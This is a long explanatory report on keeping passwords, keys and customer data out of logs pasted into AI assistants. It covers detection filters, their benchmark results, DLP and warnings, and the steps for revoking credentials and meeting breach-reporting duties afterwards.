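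A rule that redacts log fields by name still applies when an engineer switches on DEBUG logging, provided the rule is in the component that handles every log line. It fails if a developer gives a field an unexpected name, such as `pw2`.

A log without secrets is safe to paste into a chat, a support case or a public bug report, and an agent can read it without picking up a password. Nobody has measured how much keeping secrets out of logs reduces the number in prompts. The closest evidence is a server set-up script that watchTowr found on a code-formatting site. It exposed few passwords because the people who wrote it had kept them out of the file.

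### Three ways to recognise a secret

The filters described below detect secrets by looking for known patterns, measuring how random a string is, or using a language model to judge the string in context.

A long-term AWS key ID is `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Few other strings have this format, so a one-line rule finds nearly all of these key IDs. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a web traffic scanner with 134 such rules, for keys from companies including AWS, GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another 52 rules apply only when a word associated with the vendor appears near the value. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials in the code that websites send to browsers, finds that matching exact formats gives fewer false alarms than searching for random-looking strings.

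The secret half of the AWS key is 40 random-looking characters with no prefix, so a pattern rule can identify it only from the label `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` in front of it. A filter that matches only the prefix would remove line 1 and leave line 2. An attacker needs both halves to use the key, but the ID isn't secret on its own and may appear in other logs.

SecretSifter also has a rule for database addresses. This kind of rule can find the password on line 6 from its position between a colon and an @ sign, whatever the password is. It can't find the password if the engineer types "I tried autumn26 and it still refuses the connection".

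Randomness is useful for keys with no known format. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which depends on how often each character occurs in the string:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the string taken up by one character, and the sum covers each distinct character. A string of identical letters scores 0. In `autumn26`, u appears twice among the eight characters and the other six appear once each, so the score is (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75 bits per character.

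SecretSifter's default entropy threshold is 3.5. A string needs at least 12 different characters to exceed it, and an eight-character string can't score more than 3, even if it is random. On its own, this test therefore misses every password shorter than 12 characters, including strong ones. Long, randomly generated passwords are easier to detect and also harder to guess.

Scoring strings by randomness also causes false alarms. The shop's internal server name scores 3.84, higher than the AWS key ID does. *Secrets That Survive Everything* mentions that encoded images and file names containing hashes also score high but are harmless, and recommends checking for a label such as `apiKey` beside the value.

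A language model can use the surrounding text to help judge whether a string is a real secret. *Argus* (2025) describes a system that searches code for patterns and then gives the matches to a language model as evidence. The model checks the string, the code around it and how the rest of the project uses it. One aim is to discard fake credentials, such as a web address with `readonly` as both user name and password. A person can recognise this as a placeholder because it is readable.

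A real password such as `autumn26` can be as readable as a placeholder and appear in the same position in an address, so software that has learned to ignore obvious placeholders may also ignore the passwords people find easiest to remember. The classifier that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained had the same weakness, because its two most important features were a string's entropy and its share of digits.

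The table shows how the three methods handle the sample log if we treat its dummy AWS keys as real. The scores come from the formula, and the last column is a judgement about a typical model.

| Item in the sample log | Known pattern | Randomness (threshold 3.5) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key ID, line 1 | Yes, from its prefix | Yes, 3.68 | Probably |
| AWS secret key, line 2 | Only with its label | Yes, 4.66 | Probably |
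| Session token, line 4 | Only with its label | Yes, 3.98 | Probably |
| Email address, line 5 | Yes, from its format | No, just under 3.50 | Yes |
| `autumn26`, line 6 | Only inside a database address | No, 2.75 | Uncertain |
| Server name, line 8 | Only with a rule for the shop's own names | Yes, 3.84 | Uncertain |

If an engineer filters prompts with a language model that another company hosts, that company receives any password the filter is meant to catch. To avoid this, the engineer needs a model small enough to run on a laptop.

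### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI adapted a model called Privacy Filter to clean chats before contractors read them. The public version is free to download, and OpenAI emphasises that it is small enough to run locally, so that unfiltered text never leaves the machine. It handles up to 128,000 tokens at once, probably a few thousand log lines. The user runs a command on a file and gets the text back with placeholders where the sensitive strings were.

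The model card OpenAI (2026) published in April lists eight categories: people's names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web or IP addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers and secrets. The model labels every token, using up to 128 tokens on either side as context, and a second step joins the labels into whole items.

OpenAI's headline result is an F1 score of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of invented texts containing personal details. F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the marked text that really was sensitive, and recall (R) is the share of the sensitive text that the filter marked:

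F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Privacy Filter had a precision of 94% and a recall of 98%, for an F1 score of 96%. Recall is the share of sensitive text that the filter catches, and it cannot be determined from F1 alone. A filter with 98% precision and 94% recall would also score 96%, but it would miss 6% of the sensitive text instead of 2%. The test texts were not server logs, and the score combines secrets with names, addresses and all other types of sensitive text.

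OpenAI tested the filter's detection of secrets separately on CredData, a collection of program files containing strings that look like credentials. Recall was 96.5% and precision was 74.7%, so about a quarter of what the filter marked was harmless. These figures are calculated per token, which gives long keys more weight than short passwords. If a file contained one 800-token private key and ten three-token passwords, a filter that found the key but missed all ten passwords would have a recall of 96.4%.

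In another test, OpenAI ran the filter on short invented sentences. The filter found 71% of the secrets when a clue such as "my password is" came just before the secret, 42% when the clue came after it, and 36% when there was no clue. It found at least 96% of email addresses in all three cases.

The sentences were artificial, but they suggest how the filter might handle the sample log. The AWS secret key and the session token both come after a label. The address on line 6 doesn't contain the word "password", so `autumn26` is closer to the version without a clue, although the format of the address may help.

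According to the model card, the filter can also miss new credential formats, a project's own token patterns, and secrets split up by other characters. In one set of OpenAI's tests, where the sensitive strings had extra spaces inside them, recall across all types was 63%. Text copied from a terminal sometimes has breaks in odd places too. The filter can also remove hashes and other harmless strings that an assistant might need.

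OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to leave example keys alone. The AWS keys in the sample log are dummies, so a team that tested the filter on that log might see the keys come back unchanged and wrongly conclude that the filter doesn't work.

### What outside tests of redaction found

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 text datasets in 14 languages. On the dataset where OpenAI reported 96%, Uppala got an F1 of 85.5%. Part of the difference is that Uppala counted only whole items with exactly the right boundaries; OpenAI's own figure for whole items is 92.6%. On invented medical questions, the filter found 82% of the personal details, but only 32% of the items it marked were correct. On English financial documents, it found only 49% of the personal details.

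Privacy Filter still beat Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction tool, on every English dataset of personal data. Uppala included no server logs, and broke down the results by type for names, contact details, account numbers and dates, but not for secrets.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) does include logs. The team, from the networking and security company A10 Networks, labelled 200 documents by hand. Privacy Filter's average score was 0.58 overall, 0.62 on code, 0.40 on terminal text and only 0.23 on logs.

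The 23% is an R-Score, not the share of secrets caught in logs. R-Score is the researchers' own measure, which rises when a filter covers items that nobody should share, such as API keys, and falls when it removes harmless text. A filter that caught four of five secrets in a log but also blanked parts of five harmless strings would score 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.40, despite catching 80% of the secrets. Logs are full of numbers and identifiers that a filter could blank by mistake. The low score shows that Privacy Filter handles logs badly, but not how many passwords it would let through.

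People make mistakes too. The same researchers asked 85 people to redact documents by hand, and on average they marked 89.4% of the items that should always be redacted. The participants weren't handling an outage, and their documents included emails and legal texts but not logs, which the researchers left to specialists.

Speed isn't much of an obstacle to automatic redaction. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, 2026) compares four designs for removing personal details before a program calls a language model. The three that used software that recognises names, alone or combined with fixed patterns, caught everything in the test set, and the fastest of them had a median delay of about 13 milliseconds. Yashwant recommends against relying on patterns alone. A perfect score on a researcher's own test set is weak evidence about other text, and the study covered personal data such as phone numbers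 and birth dates, not passwords.

### How often at least one secret gets through

A filter that catches 95% of secrets will often miss at least one when a log contains many. If a log contains 20 sensitive items and the filter catches each one independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At least one item therefore escapes in about 64% of such pastes. To get that down to 5%, the filter would have to catch about 99.7% of items. At the 89.4% that people managed by hand, at least one item would escape about 89% of the time.

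A filter's mistakes aren't independent. If the 20 items are copies of one session token, the filter will probably catch or miss all of them, and the risk is closer to 5% than to 64%. The calculation is more realistic for a log with data from 20 customers or a configuration file with 20 different passwords. It also treats all items alike, although leaking one administrator's key can do more harm than leaking 19 email addresses.

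A second filter can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each catches 95% of items, both miss only one item in 400, and a paste containing 20 items leaks at least one about 5% of the time. Two filters that use similar patterns will miss the same passwords, so a rule for database addresses combined with a model that reads context would be a better pair than two lists of key prefixes.

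A filter should also use the same placeholder every time a given value appears. In a longer log than the sample, the assistant could then match two errors to the same session without receiving the token.

### Filters on the laptop, in the browser and on the network

Developers already use secret scanning to avoid publishing keys. GitHub's default settings block an upload to a public project if it contains a recognisable secret. This doesn't cover text pasted into a chat, but a similar check on copied text could catch an AWS key before it got there.

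The user may also be able to switch the check off. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor who administered systems for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had disabled the GitHub feature that blocks secrets. The contractor's public GitHub project, "Private-CISA", created in November 2025, contained administrator credentials for three accounts on AWS's government cloud and a file of readable passwords for dozens of internal systems. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, found the project and saw from its history that the contractor had disabled the feature.

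Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspected that the contractor was using GitHub to move work between an office laptop and a home computer. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data. The case shows that a default setting guards against accidents, but not against someone who finds it a nuisance. Although the case involved no AI assistant and no reported outage, an engineer may well react the same way when a control blocks a log during an incident.

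Many of the contractor's passwords consisted of the platform's name and the current year. GitHub's check might have stopped the AWS keys, but it probably wouldn't have recognised a password like that. The randomness test couldn't catch an invented example, `jenkins2026`, either, because it has only nine different characters.

An employer has more control over data loss prevention (DLP) software. One version runs in the browser and inspects text when the employee pastes or sends it. Another runs on the company's network and has to decrypt traffic before inspecting it. The browser version doesn't cover an assistant in a terminal, the network version covers only traffic that passes through it, and neither covers an engineer's own phone on a mobile connection.

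Davis (2026), in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a paper for the security training institute SANS, argues that DLP products are not keeping up with AI. They use some machine learning but still rely mostly on patterns or keywords. If so, a firm that adds DLP to a pattern-based scanner on its laptops would have two filters that both miss a password like `autumn26`. Davis tested whether language models could do better.

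Sellers are more optimistic. Palo Alto Networks, which sells DLP for employees' computers, promises in *Securing Data in the AI Era* that combining it with teaching employees as they work reduces both risk and friction. Zscaler's count of violations doesn't settle whether that is true, because it doesn't show how many real secrets stayed inside the company. Independent testing has started. *Can Your Security Stack Handle AI?* (Roth, 2025), another SANS paper, assessed companies' existing controls because it was uncertain whether they could handle the risks of generative AI.

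During an outage, strict blocking could stop an engineer from sending any useful part of a log, because ordinary logs contain IP addresses, hashes and customer numbers. The person who can approve an exception may be asleep. Software that removes the secret and lets the rest through would give the engineer less reason to bypass the control.

### Warnings at the moment of sending

A warning leaves the decision to the user. The best available test of warnings is a small study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT to summarise text, search long documents such as contracts, and draft emails. The researchers had put personal details into the material and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

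In the first session, the students had no help. Eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy and sent most of the sensitive details. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth. The panel listed these details and offered to replace each one with a label, a vaguer version or a fake value. With the panel, the students masked or left out most of the sensitive details.

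That is a large change, but the study probably overstates how well such a warning would work in an office. Every student had the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers swapped the two sets of tasks between students, so a difference between the sets is unlikely to explain it. A researcher was also on every call, muted and off camera, and the sessions were far calmer than an outage.

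Some students sent flagged details anyway, often because they thought the chatbot needed them to give a good answer. Two found the repeated warnings tedious, especially when they didn't think the flagged item was sensitive. An engineer pasting logs would probably see many more false alarms than these students.

Three students at first thought the panel had already removed the details it listed. An engineer who made the same mistake during an outage could send a live password to a provider. Replacing credentials automatically and asking the engineer only about doubtful cases would avoid this. The study's panel didn't look for credentials, so the results apply more directly to Dana Reed's email address than to the AWS key.

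There seems to be no independent field data on how many employees stop when a warning appears. An employer with DLP software could collect it by recording how often staff cancel, edit or send the prompt after a warning. But an employee who cancels could still send the same text from a phone.

### Written rules and training

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to train staff not to paste passwords, one-time codes or customer records into AI tools unless the organisation has explicitly approved it and has safeguards in place. This advice is sensible, and an employer needs such a rule before it can fairly discipline anyone, but nobody has shown how many secrets the rule keeps out of prompts.

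The student study suggests that knowing the rule isn't enough. Before it began, all ten students mentioned leaving out sensitive information as a way to protect it, but most still sent it. When the panel later offered written answers to questions about privacy, only two students opened them and one read parts of them. Similarly, the survey of public employees described earlier found that knowledge of security made little difference to people under heavy time pressure.

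Training can still teach a specific technique, such as masking individual details. Only three of the ten students mentioned it before the study, and all ten did at least a week afterwards. On-call engineers could practise replacing the values in a sample log during an exercise. After surveying 536 security and IT practitioners in 2026, SANS recommended moving AI governance out of policy documents and into the controls people use every day.

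### Blocking AI sites

A company can block AI websites on its computers and network, as Samsung did in effect when it banned ChatGPT. On devices the company controls, a block is simple and should stop nearly all pasting into the listed sites, but it can't stop pasting into sites that aren't on the list.

A block can also fail when someone gets permission to bypass it. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for its employees, and that Gottumukkala asked for special access soon after he arrived. Some of the documents were labeled "for official use only".

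Four unnamed officials said the uploads set off automated security alerts and led to a review by the department, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT, but said he had an authorised temporary exception and last used it in mid-July 2025, which conflicts with the officials' timeline. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* quotes CISA's statement and treats it as disproving the officials' dates, but a statement by the agency involved can't do that by itself.

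Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala in a letter on 5 February whether the allegations were accurate and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents (Grassley, 2026). If the officials are right, the alerts worked but came too late to keep the documents inside the department. Nobody has said the files contained credentials, and the case involved ordinary office work. But an exception for on-call engineers would carry a similar risk, since they handle more secrets than most staff.

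### Do bans push people onto personal accounts?

Opponents of bans often argue that staff will use personal accounts instead, where the privacy terms are worse and the employer can't see what they paste. This is plausible, but the figures people cite for it don't test it. TechRadar's *I am a cybersec expert* mentions a finding by Netskope, which sells cloud security, that 88% of people use personal cloud apps at work. That figure covers cloud apps in general and doesn't compare companies that ban AI with companies that allow it.

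Figures from two other vendors, Harmonic Security and BlackFog, suggest that personal accounts make up a minority of the problem where employers permit AI, but they can't show what the same employees would do under a ban.

A proper test of a ban would have to compare the use of personal accounts before and after it, including on phones. Otherwise the company's monitoring could show no personal account use while engineers photographed their screens and sent the pictures to an assistant. A photograph does limit how much data leaks, because it can't hold thousands of log lines.

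A ban probably reduces the number of secrets sent and makes the rest harder to find. Suppose it stopped four pastes in five and moved the fifth to a personal account. Far fewer keys would leave the company, but nobody there would know which ones to replace. The effect may be worse during an outage, when engineers have the strongest reason to break the rule.

### An approved business assistant

If staff will use an assistant anyway, an employer can give them one on business terms. A pasted secret still leaves the organization, but stricter terms cover it and it sits in an account the employer may be able to search. The employer can also run a redaction filter in front of the assistant, so engineers don't have to remember to use one.

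No published study compares how many credentials staff expose with and without an approved tool. Staff may paste more freely into a tool their employer has called safe, which could partly explain why so many of the exposures BlackFog reported involved approved tools.

The approved assistant also has to work during an outage. If engineers sign in to it through the company's central login system and that system fails, they lose access to it while their personal accounts still work. A separate emergency login would fix that. The employer could also run a model on its own hardware, separate from the systems engineers use it to repair. Logs pasted into it would stay inside the company, but the model might give worse answers, which would tempt engineers to paste the logs somewhere else.

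## What should be done once a secret has been pasted?

The employer should revoke the pasted credentials before deleting the chat. Speed matters because a thief on one group of decoy servers tried stolen AWS keys within ten seconds of taking them. Nobody can revoke customer records, so if the chat included any, the employer has to decide whether to tell a regulator and the customers.

The evidence comes from official guidance, decoy servers, keys that people published on GitHub, and data breaches in ordinary office work. None of it measures how companies respond when someone pastes a secret into an AI assistant during an outage.

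### The response in order

Suppose the on-call engineer pasted the sample log into a chat assistant at 14:10 and noticed the AWS key at 14:25.

1. Reread the message and list every credential and customer in it, including those in attached files. Note which account the engineer used, because that determines who else can read the chat and how long the provider keeps it.
2. Revoke or rotate each credential. If the engineer made a public link to the chat, switch it off at the same time.
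3. Check the access records for each credential from 14:10 until the old one stops working.
4. Save a record of what the engineer sent.
5. Delete the chat, along with any file the assistant saved separately.
6. Decide whether the shop has to notify anyone.

It is safer to revoke pasted credentials before deleting the chat, because deletion leaves them working and might destroy the best list of what to revoke. An engineer who deletes the chat in a panic may later remember the AWS key but not the database password. If the chat has a public link, closing the link is more urgent than deleting the chat, because it takes seconds and keeps more strangers from reading customer data such as email addresses.

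| Item in the sample log | What to do | What that could break | Where misuse might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key pair, lines 1 and 2 | Create a second key, move the service to it, disable the old one | Any program still using the old key | AWS's record of commands, new users and new keys |
| Session token, line 4 | Delete the session on the server | One customer has to log in again | Orders and changes in that customer's account |
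| Customer details, line 5 | Nothing can recall them | Nothing | Customers' reports of scam messages |
| Database password, line 6 | Create a second login, move the programs to it, disable the old one | Any program still using the old login | The database's login records |
| Server name, line 8 | Nothing urgent | Nothing | Unlikely to show |

The engineer can deal with the session token first, since it is the easiest. The shop should also change `autumn26` anywhere else someone has used it.

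Revoking the AWS key may not remove a thief who has already used it. In the Dragos experiment, a thief with keys stolen from prompts tried to add new users, which would have kept working after the shop disabled the original key. A thief can also use a long-term key to create temporary credentials that outlast it. Changing a database password doesn't disconnect a thief who is already logged in, because PostgreSQL, the shop's database software, checks the password only when a connection opens. The shop would also have to close any connection it didn't recognise.

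hrbrmstr used decoy servers to record two groups using stolen AWS keys, which gives some idea of what to look for in AWS's records. One group went straight to Bedrock, AWS's AI service, while the other checked how many emails the account could send and what its text-message settings were, which suggests an interest in spam or fraud. The second group made 34 requests in one second, from different internet addresses than the machines that had taken the keys. Blocking the address used to steal a key may therefore not stop the key from being used.

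An empty log is only mildly reassuring. By default, AWS logs commands such as creating a user but not each read of a stored file, and PostgreSQL doesn't log successful logins.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), the Dutch data protection regulator's annual report on breaches, describes an IT company that kept too few logs to tell what was in the large amount of data an attacker had copied. The company relied on the attacker's description of it, so some of its customers wrongly assumed that the attacker had taken no personal data about their staff or clients. The regulator tells organisations to assume the worst when they are unsure how large a cyberattack was.

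### Saving evidence without saving the password

The shop needs a record of what the engineer sent, but putting a complete copy of the log in a ticket would be another leak. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests keeping either a redacted copy or a hash of the prompt, along with the time, the user and the model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the text. If somebody later posts what they say is the shop's log, the shop can hash that text and check whether the two hashes match.

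A hash can't show which customers were in the log, so the redacted copy is more useful for deciding whom to notify. It should identify each credential, for example as "checkout service's AWS key", but leave out the value. Hashing a guessable password such as `autumn26` on its own is unsafe, because an attacker could hash millions of likely passwords and find the match.

*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists preserving evidence before containing the risk. That order makes sense for a chat that someone is about to delete, but less sense for a working key, because revoking the key destroys no evidence and delay gives a thief more time to use it. Two people could preserve the chat and revoke the key at the same time.

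### Why engineers put off revoking a key

The checkout service is failing because its database has run out of connections. If the engineer changes the database password and restarts the service to free some connections, the service will try to log in with the old password. The restart may clear the original fault, but checkout will still be down, now with a different error.

If another change causes new errors while engineers are still fixing the first fault, they also have to work out which problem caused which error. This happened in one of the Google outages that Chan and Cooper reconstructed. Engineers who remember such an outage have a good reason to wait until morning to change passwords.

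The argument for waiting to replace the secret is weaker when the service is already completely down, because a bad password can't lose the shop any more orders until the original fault is fixed. It's stronger when the outage affects only some customers, or when healthy services use the same key. Many companies don't have a list of the programs that use each key, so the engineer may have no quick way to tell whether other services depend on it.

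### Rotation with an overlap

The engineer can avoid most of this risk by letting the old and new credentials both work for a short time. For the AWS key, the steps are:

1. Create a second key with the same permissions. AWS allows each user two keys at once.
2. Give the new key to one copy of the checkout service and check that it works.
3. Move the remaining copies, and any other program that uses the key.
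4. Look up when the old key was last used, and by what. If a program still needs it, move that program too.
5. Disable the old key but don't delete it yet. If something breaks, the engineer can switch it back on in seconds.
6. Delete the old key once nothing has needed it for a while.

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises, as a general principle, that containment should be reversible, and disabling a leaked key before deleting it follows that principle. Switching the key back on reopens the leak, so it should stay on only long enough to find the overlooked program that still uses it.

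PostgreSQL normally allows only one password per user name, so the old and new passwords never work at the same time. The shop can create a second user name with the same permissions, move its programs over, and then disable the first. An administrator can usually still log in to do this when all the ordinary connections are in use, because PostgreSQL reserves a few for administrators.

The thief's copy also works during the overlap. In a routine rotation, the shop could leave both keys active for a week, but after a leak it should disable the old key within minutes or hours. Until then, the shop can restrict the old key so that AWS accepts it only from the shop's own servers, which keeps the checkout service running and stops a thief elsewhere from using the key. If the access records show a stranger already using the key, the shop should disable it immediately and accept that something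 may break.

### How long the credential works

Whether a thief can use a pasted credential depends on three lengths of time. Let L be how long the credential keeps working after the paste, T how long it takes a thief to get hold of the text, and U how long the thief then takes to try the credential. The thief gets in only if

T + U < L

and can then use the credential for L − T − U.

The best measurements of U come from the honeypots, or decoy servers, that hrbrmstr helps run. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of canary AWS keys and was using them to call Amazon's cheapest AI model ten seconds after the honeypot created them. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels used the same method and also took ten seconds. People can't read a file and set up such a request that quickly, so the thief must have automated it.

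The post gives the ten-second timing for only two of the thefts, so it isn't an average for the 52 sets of keys the servers gave out. Those keys also came from files on web servers, whereas a thief who gets hold of chats first has to find the secret among ordinary conversation. In the Dragos experiment, which did involve prompts, the thief began testing keys within hours.

The table sets these and other cases against three credentials. It assumes that the shop rotates the second one eight hours after the leak.

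| When somebody first used the credential | One-hour token | Key rotated the same day | Key never rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds after theft, in the honeypot | Works | Works | Works |
| 30 minutes after upload, in BeyondTrust's case at Okta | Works if it was less than 30 minutes old | Works | Works |
| 48 hours after upload, in watchTowr's test | Expired | Revoked | Works |

The honeypot figure covers only U, while the other two delays start when somebody uploaded the credential, so they also include T. For a pasted log, T could be anything from almost nothing to years.

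If an attacker inside the provider copies the sample log as it arrives and tries the keys ten seconds later, even a new one-hour token works for another 59 minutes and 50 seconds. That is plenty of time for a program to steal data, since the theft of Cloudflare's support cases took little more than three minutes. But if someone takes over the engineer's chat account three weeks later and reads the old conversations, only the key that nobody rotated still works, because the one-hour token has expired and the other key was rotated the day it was pasted.

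Scheduled rotation limits the harm from old copies of a key but does little to stop a thief who acts quickly. hrbrmstr gives the example of a key that leaks at 09:00 in a company that rotates its keys every night. A thief as fast as the one in the honeypot would have a working key for most of the day.

Leaked keys often go unrotated. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, retested secrets from public GitHub that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A year earlier, the share was nearly 70%, so owners disabled fewer than one in ten of the secrets that still worked during 2025.

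This figure covers keys in published code, not keys in prompts. Some of the owners were probably hobbyists, and some may never have learned about the leak. An engineer who notices the AWS key in a chat at 14:25 knows about it, which should make revocation more likely. The figure still suggests that a leaked key may keep working for years if nobody deals with it in the first few days.

GitGuardian also found that a company would overlook 46% of critical secrets if it prioritised only those a tool could confirm as working. For example, a tool outside the shop's private network can't test `autumn26` because it can't reach the database. The shop should treat that password as live without waiting for proof.

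### Limited permissions and short-lived credentials

The canary keys in the honeypot were temporary, but the thief used them before they expired. They did no harm because hrbrmstr had attached a policy that denied every action, so all the attempts to run an AI model failed. The only requests that succeeded came from the second group, which asked AWS whose keys they were.

A real service needs some permissions, but the same kind of policy can deny its key everything else. Suppose the shop's checkout service uses AWS only to save receipts in one storage area. Its key should only be able to write receipts there. A thief could fill the storage with rubbish, but couldn't read old invoices, create users or run AI models at the shop's expense. The limits also make the damage easier to assess, since the shop can rule out anything the key never had permission to do.

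Limited permissions can't protect data that the service needs. The checkout service has to read and write orders, so a thief with its database login can probably do the same.

Short-lived credentials reduce L without anyone acting. A server on AWS can request a temporary key, use it for an hour or so, and fetch the next one automatically. If the engineer pastes a log containing such a key, the checkout service will soon switch to a new one, with no risk that the change breaks the service mid-outage. But the shop then depends on the system that issues the keys. If that system fails, every program that relies on it loses access when its current key expires, which could turn a small outage into a large one.

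A canary credential can also warn the shop. If the shop keeps a canary AWS key among the checkout service's settings, the start-up dump that exposed the real key will print the canary too, and anyone who pastes that log will paste both. A thief who tries both keys will set off an alarm. In the honeypot, such an alarm could have arrived within seconds, before the thief's program had finished. But a thief might try only the real key, so the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that nobody has the log.

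The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends practising for incidents that involve AI, including data leaks. The shop could use the exercise to time a real rotation of the checkout key on a quiet afternoon. If that takes three hours because nobody knows which programs use the key, the shop has found a problem that would be much worse during an outage.

### When a pasted customer record is a reportable breach

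The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to personal data being lost, changed, destroyed, or disclosed or accessed without authority. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks.

The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applied the data breach rules to chatbots in August 2024, after several organisations reported that staff had shared patients' or customers' data with one. According to its *Caution* (2024), an employee who enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules causes a data breach, because the company behind the chatbot may then gain unauthorised access to the data. If the employer allows the use, it isn't a breach, but it is often unlawful for other reasons.

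The regulator described two cases, neither of which involved an outage. In one, which was close to the shop's situation, an employee of a telecommunications company had entered a file that included customers' addresses. In the other, somebody at a doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data.

So whether the same ten lines sent to the same AI company count as a breach depends on what the employer had approved. An employer that never made any rule fits neither of the regulator's descriptions. It would be safer treating the paste as a breach, since it can hardly argue that it authorised something it had never considered. The law firm Alston & Bird is slightly more cautious than the regulator, saying that this kind of access "may" constitute a breach.

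An organisation must report a breach to the regulator only if it puts people's rights and freedoms at risk, according to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. It has 72 hours to do so after becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It has to keep an internal record of the breach even if it doesn't report it.

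Suppose the engineer used a personal account against the shop's rules, and the log exposed one customer's email address, order number and order total, along with a session token that may belong to that customer. If the shop deletes the session, finds no sign that anyone used it, and removes the chat, it could reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is low and record its reasons. If the log covered 5,000 customers or included any medical details, not disclosing the exposure would be much harder to justify.

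The credentials can matter more than line 5, even though an AWS key or a database password isn't a customer record. If a stranger used `autumn26` to read the orders database, the breach includes every customer in it. The shop therefore can't decide whether to notify anyone until somebody has checked the access records. If there are no useful records, the regulator's advice to assume the worst suggests that the shop should report the breach.

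A useful notice to Dana Reed would warn her about fake payment requests. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that an attacker stole customer data from a large travel company in 2025, and customers soon received personal emails asking them to pay a further part of the trip price. Victims of other breaches complained to the regulator that organisations had warned them about fraud without making clear what else they could do.

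Figures published by the Eerste Kamer suggest that reporting a breach is unlikely to lead to a formal investigation, which some employers may fear enough to hesitate. The Dutch regulator received 37,839 breach reports in 2024. It formally investigated 28 of them and followed up another 11,024 more closely than the rest. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that failing to report a breach can itself lead to enforcement and fines.

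These reports can't show how often staff paste customer data into chatbots, because the regulator's published breakdown has no category for AI tools. The regulator received 39,407 reports in 2025, nearly two-thirds of them about letters.

The reporting rules may soon loosen. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Under a higher threshold, a paste that exposed one customer's order would probably not need a report. The law firm White & Case (2026) expects the longer deadline to make very little difference to most companies, because their first report is only an outline, with details to follow.

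The change isn't law yet, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two sides then have to negotiate.

### The New South Wales case

The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, runs a programme that offers to buy homes in an area that flooded badly in 2022, or to help owners pay to rebuild or raise them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' data to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows.

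The public found out almost seven months later. The authority announced the breach on Monday 6 October, a public holiday, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* and GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025).

The NSW Reconstruction Authority estimated in its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that up to 3,000 people might be affected. It explained that it had to go through every row and wanted to be sure it notified the right people. It did not give the date it first learned of the upload, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from discovering the breach and how much from analysing it.

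A later statement, the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, put the number at 2,031. The spreadsheet contained their names, contact details, addresses, dates of birth, sensitive health information and some comments on their finances. It held no bank details and no passport, driving licence, tax file or Medicare (public health insurance) numbers. The authority reported the breach to the state's Privacy Commissioner, as state law requires, and gave applicants access to a government service that helps people protect their identities.

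The authority found no evidence that the data had appeared online or that a third party had opened it, and considered the risk of misuse low. Government security staff searched the internet and the dark web. Such a search can find published data or data offered for sale, but not a copy on an AI company's servers. Neither statement mentions asking OpenAI to delete the spreadsheet.

Unlike the shop with its AWS key, the authority had no credential to revoke, so it could only work out whose data had been uploaded and tell them. It needed forensic analysts to identify those people, even though it knew which spreadsheet the contractor had uploaded. An employer that learns only that somebody pasted "some logs" into a personal account would be in a worse position. The Dutch city of Eindhoven had a similar problem when its staff put residents' and colleagues' data into public AI tools. *AI in the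 Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes the scope and impact of that breach as unclear.

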